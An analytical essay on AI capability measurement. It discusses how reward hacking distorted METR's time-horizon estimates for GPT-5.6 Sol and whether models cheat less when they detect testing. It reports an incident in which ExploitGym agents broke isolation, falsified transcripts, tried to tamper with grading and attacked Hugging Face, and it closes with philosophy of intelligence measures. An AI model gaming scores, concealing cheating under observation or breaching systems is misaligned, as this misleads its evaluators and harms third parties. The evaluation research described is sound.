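The clearest case of cheating spoiling a measurement is METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and its best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of its success rate against the human times to find where it crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

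In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Both are reward hacking, because the model obtained information it wasn't supposed to have but didn't alter the scoring.

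METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treats a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as a success | over 270 hours | not given |

To see how the same runs can lead to such different results, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of three lengths.

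| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Runs with cheating | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating is a failure | Success rate if discarded | Success rate if cheating is a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 88% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops below 50 percent on tasks of about 10 hours. If the tester discards runs with cheating, the rate drops to 50 percent at 64 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls below 80 percent, so the horizon is beyond the longest task and can't be estimated from the data.

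The 64-hour figure depends on two runs. The horizon would have been about 23 hours if the run that succeeded without cheating had failed, and more than 64 hours if the run that failed without cheating had succeeded. METR had the same problem, because discarding the runs with cheating left it with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of its interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

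Discarding runs can also bias the result. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) studies coding tasks built from bugs that programmers have already fixed, where a model may try to find the real fix in its environment instead of working it out. A model can gain the most from this on problems it can't solve honestly. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated mainly on the problems it found hardest, the runs left after METR discarded the cheating ones would include too few of those problems.

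METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This has a different weakness, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. If METR caught every case of cheating and raised no false alarms, 11.3 hours would be a cautious estimate of what the model could do. But any cheating METR missed counts as a success and raises the estimate, so 11.3 hours could be too low or too high.

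METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It says the measurement depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating, and that 270 hours is well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. It also believes the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

The choice makes a large difference to the model's rank. At 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR relied on other evidence to decide, namely the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post because METR had seen confidential information, but METR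 says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

METR has since added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models designed tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Longer tasks may allow METR to measure longer horizons, but METR would still have to decide how to count cheating. When people judge the work, the model has no hidden answer to find, though it might still mislead the judges.

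### Whether a score should count cheating

Finding a flaw in a test takes skill, so a measure of ability should arguably give credit for it. Legg and Hutter's formula does, because it counts reward however the agent gets it. Anyone assessing how dangerous a model might be also has good reason to care whether it can get past restrictions.

If cheating counts as success, the time horizon credits a model with the wrong amount of skill. METR rates a task by how long a person takes to do it honestly. Suppose a task takes a person 60 hours, but anyone who looks in the right place can find the answer in one hour. A model that finds the answer there has done a one-hour task. Counting this as success on a 60-hour task is a mistake, even if cheating is a real ability. To measure that ability, METR would have to time people cheating too.

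This is why a time horizon of 270 hours is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can do nearly seven weeks of a person's work. A company's unsolved problem has no hidden answer for the model to find. It is more reasonable to conclude that the score no longer measures the model's ability to do the tasks.

A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it honestly. To find out, testers can close the loophole and run the task again, which replaces the disputed run with an honest success or failure. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting whether the cheating persists after the loophole is closed. A capable model may find another loophole, so testers may have to repeat this several times.

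### How well testers can detect cheating

Testers have to notice cheating before they can choose how to count it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) points out that testers often look for it by having a language model read the agent's reasoning afterwards, and calls for more reliable measurement.

Testers can make cheating easier to spot by planting opportunities for it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks and tested seven models. AI judges classified 20.8 percent of Kimi K2.5's solutions as reward hacking, the lowest share, and 76.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's, the highest. In half the runs, the prompt told the model not to use strategies that would work only on the test. This instruction was not enough to make the scores reliable. It reduced cheating by about 6 percentage points on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8.3 points more often with it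 than without it.

A tester can't correct a score with a model's usual rate of cheating either, because that rate varies a lot between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 11 percent on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Its rate is 4.1 percent on a tracker that the security company Gray Swan published on 1 December 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. On a third, unfinished benchmark, it is about 30 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* had already warned against combining results from different tests into one rate.

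The figure of about 30 percent comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post about whether models cheat less when they know that someone is testing them. On one task with a planted shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. Telling the model in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour lowered the rate to 7 percent. The same addition lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The cheating was also easy to miss. Some of Fable 5.2's runs looked like false alarms until peralice noticed that the numbers in the model's account of its solution differed from those in its code.

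If this effect is common, a low rate of cheating may mean only that the model recognised the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Nobody has shown that this explains the low rate, but it makes the rate weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

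METR similarly worries that a model might learn to avoid detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR might therefore become more concerned if a later model showed far less open cheating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes about 5 percent of the agents in the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly all the rest to an unreleased OpenAI model.

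OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

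Submitting those flags would have been reward hacking, and it could have given the agents perfect scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag. If a third of the tasks are impossible, an honest agent can't score more than about 67 percent, so a higher score is evidence of cheating. Impossible tasks can therefore help testers detect cheating, but here they also encouraged it by leading agents to search widely for another way to pass.

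The agents didn't know how easy the scorer was to satisfy. They had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that a program would read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. Many therefore worked on ways to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their transcripts or interfere with the grading. These were attempts at wireheading. A falsified transcript would have deceived the imagined scorer much as the picture taped over the camera deceived the parcel robot's scoring program. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained some false results, but all the ones that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials.

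The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents joined it. They were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that understanding the scorer seems to have been a more important motive than stealing solutions. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. These figures are rough because an AI system classified the agents, the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

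Breaking into the site was a search for information that might make cheating possible. It wasn't in itself reward hacking or wireheading, because it didn't change anyone's score. It also took considerable skill at attacking computer systems. An ExploitGym score wouldn't have captured that skill, since an agent could have got full marks without it.

The incident gives some support to Cohen's argument that capable agents will investigate the process behind their reward. It isn't a clean test, because many of the agents had tasks they could pass only by cheating.

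### What cheating doesn't show about what models want

Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods produce models that "want high scores" and increasingly cheat to get them. The agents' preoccupation with the scorer fits this claim well. Their written reasoning is better evidence of motive than a score alone, although it may omit some of what influenced them.

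But several agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to provide information for the others. One with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run for this purpose, but other agents persuaded it. It had reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to nothing, so it may have had little to lose. Others shared discoveries that brought them no obvious benefit, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do. The sharing might have come from a wish to help, or from habit, since OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

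GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's test is even harder to interpret. A model might cheat because it wants a high score, because it wants to finish the task by any available means, or because similar shortcuts earned reward in training. The last explanation needs no special motive, since *Coding or Cheating?* notes that training reinforces a shortcut that earns reward just as it would a real solution. Turner's argument implies that a system can keep a habit produced by reward even if it doesn't care about reward.

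In one version of a 2025 experiment, Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Both versions of the model cheated almost constantly on the coding tasks, so a tester who looked only at those tasks couldn't have told which version would go on to sabotage other work.

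## Whether the measure confuses planning ability with physical capability

A model that cheats gets a result without the ability the tester meant to measure. A rich or strong agent can do the same without breaking any rule, because its wealth or strength may let it succeed with a mediocre plan. A measure based on achievement might then rate the agent as highly intelligent.

### The billion-dollar objection

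Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the forum discussion *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a user called MichaelA points out that a billion dollars would vastly increase his ability to do this. Yet the money wouldn't make him any more intelligent. Strength, charisma, good looks and powerful friends also help with many goals.

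Restricting the definition of intelligence to "mental" abilities would require defining "mental", and listing examples such as learning and remembering wouldn't explain what they have in common. MichaelA suggests that intelligence helps an agent both choose plans that serve its values and carry them out, while wealth and strength mainly help with carrying them out. For example, a woman who wants to make human extinction less likely might have a counterproductive plan. A billion dollars would let her pursue it faster, whereas more knowledge and better reasoning might help her notice the problem. He cares about the distinction because he thinks making well-intentioned people more intelligent is more often good than making them more powerful.

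The suggestion works well for strength but less well for money, because money can buy plans. Someone with no sense of direction can hire a driver who knows the city. Her routes improve at once, although she has learned nothing about the streets. Denying her credit for the better routes means saying that the driver's planning ability isn't hers, which requires a line between an agent and the things it uses.

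A commenter in the same discussion makes this distinction, arguing that the objection confuses power, the ability to achieve goals in one fixed environment, with the ability to earn reward in many. A billion dollars is part of the state of the world. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent brings only its way of reasoning to every environment, so its money does not affect its score. The same reply applies to the presidents in Patel's example, who would not bring their armies either.

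MichaelA replied that a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job and any country, between 1900 and 2020, which is surely a wide range of environments. Knowing when US presidents were born and died is useful far less often, though people usually count knowledge as part of intelligence. This doesn't answer the commenter's point, because a resource can be useful almost everywhere and still belong to the environment. He argues more convincingly that strength and charisma seem to belong to the person who has them, and that in humans they come from the body, just as intelligence does. It isn't obvious why only intelligence should count as part of the agent.

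The commenter answered that the formula scores learning algorithms. An algorithm can have social skills built in, or learn them quickly, so in a sense it can be charismatic, but it can't be physically strong. Charisma therefore belongs partly to the algorithm, which knows what to say, and partly to the body, which may have a pleasant voice. The commenter granted that the boundary becomes fuzzier when the agent is part of the world it acts on. MichaelA accepted that the definition works under these assumptions. His only complaint was that Legg and Hutter's survey of definitions omits them, which he didn't consider a very important oversight.

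The commenter is right about the formula. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an action is just a symbol from a finite list, such as "left", "right", "up" and "down". The environment determines what happens next, including whether anything rises when the agent sends "up".

### Two robots with the same policy

Suppose two robots run the same program, and so follow the same policy, but one has a stronger arm. Each attempts ten lifting tasks. The robot with the stronger arm completes eight, and the other completes three.

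If the arm is part of the environment, there is one agent, and it has acted in two environments. Its value is 0.8 with the strong arm and 0.3 with the weak one. If the two environments have equal weight, the policy averages 0.55, and both robots get that score because they both follow it. If the arm is part of the agent, there are two agents, which score 0.8 and 0.3 on the same ten tasks.

A warehouse manager who is buying one of the robots needs to know that it will lift eight crates or three. An engineer who is choosing a program for next year's robots needs the score for the policy. Suppose she is considering a second program, B, which uses a plank as a lever when a crate won't move:

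| Program | With the strong arm | With the weak arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

If she compared program A on a strong arm with program B on a weak one, she would see 0.8 against 0.5 and choose the worse program. Trying both programs with both arms prevents this mistake. It also shows that changing the arm makes an average difference of 0.45, three times as much as changing the program.

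How much the program contributes depends on the arm's strength. Program B adds 0.1 with the strong arm and 0.2 with the weak one, because a lever is most useful to a robot that can't lift the crate directly. Strength therefore affects which plan an agent should choose, even if it doesn't help the agent make that choice.

Psychologists can't change a person's body between tests, so they have tried to find tasks in which the body matters less. Legg and Hutter recount that Francis Galton's early tests measured reaction times and physical coordination, while Alfred Binet's 1905 test focused on more complex mental tasks. David Wechsler later wanted to include non-verbal problems as well, because he thought Binet's tests put deaf people at a disadvantage.

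### Cognitive tasks and fair interfaces

In one version of his report, Ngo took Legg's definition to be about cognitive tasks. He explains in a footnote that even a task that looks physical can count as cognitive. The environment includes a specification of the channels through which the agent perceives and acts, including any motors, so the agent only has to process incoming information and communicate outgoing information. For the lifting robots, the task is to turn camera pictures into motor commands, and the arm's strength is part of the task's description.

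This agrees with the formula but doesn't quite match the way people talk. Most people call juggling a physical skill, but it would count as mostly cognitive because it depends largely on sending the right commands to the muscles at the right moment.

Speed is harder to classify as planning ability or physical capability. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and environment take turns, and the agent has unlimited time to choose each action. A robot that needs an hour to work out how to catch a falling cup can therefore score as well as one that needs a tenth of a second, although in a real kitchen the slower robot would fail to catch it. One could say that the faster robot thinks better, or that it thinks equally well but has a better processor, which is physical equipment. The difference in speed could be very large for machines. Ngo notes that transistors pass signals about four million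 times as fast as neurons, and that such a speedup would allow a machine to do years of human thinking in minutes or hours.

Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, also gives planning a place of its own, but he contrasts it with another mental ability. He calls this "solving", and it means dealing with the uncertainty immediately ahead, as in choosing a single chess move. Planning means dividing a goal into a sequence of smaller ones. His formula for intelligence is

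$$\text{intelligence} = \text{solving} \times (\alpha + \beta \times \text{planning}), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

If α and β are both 0.5, an agent with 0.8 for solving and 0.5 for planning scores 0.6. An agent that can't solve anything scores 0, however well it plans.

Tools, technology and help from others enter the theory separately, as "proxies". A proxy improves an agent's performance, but it also makes the goal less difficult, so the agent gets less credit for reaching it:

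$$\text{score} = \frac{C}{Q + H} \times \frac{I}{Q}$$

Here C is the goal's complexity, Q is the agent's expected ability, H is the help from the proxy, and I is the agent's actual performance. Suppose a worker has to clear a collapsed building, with C = 10 and Q = 5. By hand, he performs at I = 0.4 and scores 10/5 × 0.4/5 = 0.16. A crane with H = 5 doubles his performance to 0.8, but his score is 10/10 × 0.8/5, which is still 0.16. If the crane had raised his performance only to 0.6, his score would have fallen to 0.12.

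This is a sensible way to avoid crediting the worker with what the crane did. But Hochberg defines a proxy as any support that wasn't part of the system at its inception. A strong arm would count as part of a robot if it was built in, but as a proxy if it was added a day later. Two robots that can do exactly the same things could therefore get different scores.

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) distinguishes a task from the interface through which a subject performs it. Its example is Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Any test that required speech or writing would have given her a score of zero, although she could think.

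One proposal is to give every subject the same task but adapt the interface to each, then use the subject's best result, much as a tester might take a model's best score over several prompts. The interface includes timing. A chimpanzee called Ayumu can remember where the numerals 1 to 9 are on a screen after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to see and recall the position of even one. A tester who used such short exposures for every task would miss much of what people can do.

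Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that a fair interface must neither add information about the task nor hide any. This rules out an interface that gives away part of the answer, but two interfaces can give the same information and still not be equally fair. If the task is to factor 391, showing the number as "17 × 23" adds no information but leaves the subject nothing to do. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognise that translating between interfaces can take computation and say that further constraints are necessary, but they don't work them out.

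Scoring programs by their best result instead of their average can also change their ranking. The two lifting programs keep their order, scoring 0.8 and 0.9 with their best arms. Suppose a third program completes eight tasks with either arm. It has the highest average, 0.80 against B's 0.70, but B still has the best single result. The average favours a program that copes with any body over one that does very well only with the right body, and the maximum can reverse that order. Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted sum, so it works like the average.

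An untried interface might raise the maximum, just as an untried prompt might. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that a long search for the right interface can end up training the subject.

### Software and the machine that runs it

All these proposals assume that an agent's mind can be separated from its body. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) calls this assumption "computational dualism" when AI researchers make it about software. Descartes held that mind and body are different substances that interact through the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. Bennett thinks AI researchers have recreated this picture, with software as the mind, hardware as the body, and an interpreter, which turns the program into behaviour, as the gland.

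The trouble is that software does nothing without an interpreter. In Bennett's informal notation, the result of running a program is

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the interpreter and f₃ is the world. The same file might be a chess program on one processor and meaningless on another. A claim about how well f₁ performs therefore depends on f₂, and Bennett concludes that no claim about software alone can be objective. He sees Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's rank depends on the reference machine as one case of this larger problem.

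The argument is strong against casual claims that code is intelligent, but weaker against the formula. A policy in Legg and Hutter's framework is a rule for choosing actions, so it corresponds to the software and the interpreter together. If speed doesn't matter, two computers that run a chess program correctly follow the same policy. Leike and Hutter's proof also isn't about a processor, because their reference machine sets the weights of environments and doesn't run the agent. Bennett admits that his notation is imprecise on this point.

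Bennett's alternative treats the mind as part of the environment. It draws on enactivism, the view that an organism thinks with its body and surroundings. When someone works out a sum with pen and paper, for example, the pen and paper are part of the thinking. Bennett describes a task by its inputs and correct outputs, and a physical system by the inputs and outputs possible for it. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn the right policy from few examples. Reaching the upper limit would require choosing the best body as well as the best policy for each task, which would mean searching through infinitely many possibilities.

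One can't simply erase the line between hardware and software and go on preferring simplicity, measured by the length of descriptions, because the lengths depend on where the line is. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) calls hardware an "abstraction layer" between software and the world, and proves that without any such layer, every behaviour can have an equally short description. For example, in a language with a separate word for every possible behaviour, "stack the crates by weight" would be a single word, and so would any senseless sequence of movements, so one couldn't use Occam's razor to choose between them.

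### Agents that the world can rewrite

A body can also affect the mind that controls it. A robot can drop a crate on its own computer, but nothing in Legg and Hutter's formula can damage the agent's policy. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists this invulnerability among the unrealistic assumptions behind AIXI, along with perfect memory and giant computing resources. Wyeth and Hutter ask whether a history that stops represents the agent's death. The question is hard to settle partly because the framework contains no hardware that could fail.

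Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who devised the delusion box, tried to remove these assumptions in their 2012 paper "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence". As Hibbard explains it, the environment can produce a new agent at every step, including both its program and the hardware that runs it. The agent has no separate observations, because whatever it perceives is a change in the agent itself. The value of a history of agents, from the first to the one at step t, is

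$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big]$$

where ρ is the probability that the environment will produce a particular agent next, u is the utility of the history up to that point, and γ is a discount for delay.

Suppose the robot's strong arm draws so much current that each lift attempt has a 10 percent chance of wiping the robot's program, after which the robot does nothing. Until then, it completes an average of 0.8 tasks per attempt. A robot with the weak arm completes an average of 0.3 and risks no damage. If we count completed tasks as utility and ignore the discount, the strong robot can expect to complete about 5.2 tasks in ten attempts, and the weak one 3. In a hundred attempts, the strong robot can expect only about 8 and the weak one 30, because the strong arm is likely to wipe the program early on.

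An ordinary environment in Legg and Hutter's framework could simulate this damage if the agent's commands had no effect after the accident. But the score would still describe a fixed policy, even though no machine follows that policy after the accident. In Orseau and Ring's framework, a tester can score only the agent as first built, body and program together, by what it is likely to become.

The definition also limits the length of the initial program, because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long if nothing is known about the environment. It therefore includes a physical limit on memory from the beginning.

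The drawback of this realism is that ρ describes the whole universe, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. Hibbard objects that the framework gives no way to work out ρ from observations, so it can't be the basis of a solution. The framework is even less useful to a tester. Legg and Veness could approximate universal intelligence by sampling small programs as environments, but to score a real robot in Orseau and Ring's way, a tester would have to know how the world was likely to change the robot.

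### Dividing by the resources used

Another answer to the billion-dollar objection is to account for the resources an agent uses. Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by those resources, and one version of Goertzel's measure makes a similar adjustment.

Sorting books shows why measuring bits per action is attractive. Putting eight books in alphabetical order is worth 15.3 bits. A woman who looks for the book that belongs in each place needs at most seven swaps, so she gets at least 2.2 bits per swap. A man who shuffles the books at random until they are in order needs about 40,000 shuffles on average, so he gets about 0.0004 bits per shuffle. Both end up with the same shelf, but most people would say that only the woman sorted it intelligently.

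Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real machine has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they no longer had to economise. Pei Wang's definition, which requires an agent to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, would seem to exclude such machines. Legg and Hutter make a similar objection to W. D. Smith's test, which includes only problems a computer can solve in a manageable time. If a breakthrough let machines solve harder problems as well, they would surely be more intelligent.

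Dividing by brain weight gives an absurd result in the example of a rat with human abilities. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a person's about 1,350, so the rat would count as nearly 700 times as intelligent as a person with the same abilities.

Division also rewards agents for doing very little. If one program gains 1 bit in a hundredth of a second and another gains 15 bits in a second, the first scores 100 bits per second and the second 15, even if the first can never gain another bit. Schaul and colleagues similarly call it seriously flawed to let agents use as much time as they like and then weight their performance by the resources used, because "hyperactive" agents can exploit the rule.

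However, the failure of division doesn't justify ignoring resources. Legg and Hutter's measure treats the man with the books inconsistently. If he shuffles them on the shelf, every attempt uses up a round, and he may lose reward by taking so long. But he would use up no rounds if he could run through the same 40,000 arrangements in his head between two rounds. The measure therefore penalizes trial and error in the world but not in thought, and an agent with enough computing power can do its trial and error in thought instead.

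Giving every agent the same budget avoids most of these difficulties. The rat would tie with the person, the program that uses few resources would get no credit for stopping early, and the man would run out of time. Chess players already do this with a clock, and nobody divides a player's result by the minutes used. A tester could repeat the test with several budgets, since one agent may be better at quick games and another at slow ones. Someone still has to decide whether to limit time, energy or money, which is the same choice McCane's reward requires.

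Money is a particularly poor divisor. Suppose one charity has 1,000 dollars and digs one well, while another has a billion and digs 400,000. The larger charity spends 2,500 dollars per well, so dividing by money makes it look less than half as intelligent. But the small charity could pick a village where digging was easy, while the large one also had to dig through rock. Its higher costs may have nothing to do with the quality of its planning.

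Money and planning ability are also harder to separate for software. A billion dollars wouldn't make MichaelA think better on the day he received it, but it could pay for a model to reason for longer or to run as many copies at once. Ngo expects that a group of copies could divide up tasks too complex for one. By MichaelA's criterion, money spent this way counts towards intelligence because it helps the system choose its plans as well as carry them out.

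### One model in two harnesses

A language model produces text and can't press a key by itself. The harness around it turns the text into actions, shows the model the results, and determines how much of the past the model can still see. It serves the same function as the robot's arm, its eyes, and some of its memory.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Because the model was the same, the difference comes from the harness, apart from any chance variation.

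The gap in play may be smaller than it looks, because ARC Prize squares the ratio of the human baseline to the model's number of actions. A model that finished every level with about 26 percent more actions than the baseline would score 63 percent. A model that matched the baseline on most levels but failed levels carrying 37 percent of the weight would get the same score. Since leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, failed levels probably account for much of the gap.

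If OpenAI's features only preserve what the model has already seen, they add no information about the games, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule would favour the higher figure. The Standard harness would then resemble a test that Kate Allatt had to take by speaking, and the 62.7 percent would partly measure the interface.

The case for the lower figure is that deciding what to remember is part of the task. Legg and Hutter note that working memory is one of the five areas covered by the modern Stanford-Binet test. A person who took that test with an assistant keeping notes would not get credit for the assistant's work. Hochberg cites an experiment by Duncan and colleagues (2017) in which an examiner divided complex problems into parts for the test-takers. With this help, people of different abilities performed equally well. A harness that divided up a model's work in the same way could hide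 differences between models.

Running another model with both harnesses would help settle this, just as trying both programs with both arms did for the robots. Suppose a weaker model scored 20 percent with the Standard harness. If it rose to 95 percent with OpenAI's features, the features would be supplying much of the ability that the games are supposed to test. If it stayed at 20, the features would seem to help only a model that already had the necessary ability. This result would be less conclusive, because OpenAI designed the features for its own models and they might not suit another company's.

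Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model, because Astra couldn't play at all without one. The 62.7 percent is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like result, though a common harness may suit some models better than others. The 99.9 percent is more informative about what Astra can do in these games with good equipment. Anyone assessing the risks of releasing a model needs a figure of that kind, since its users won't limit themselves to the plainest harness. The lower score doesn't set a limit on what Astra can do, just as the weak robot's score of three crates out of ten doesn't set a limit on what its program can do with a better arm.
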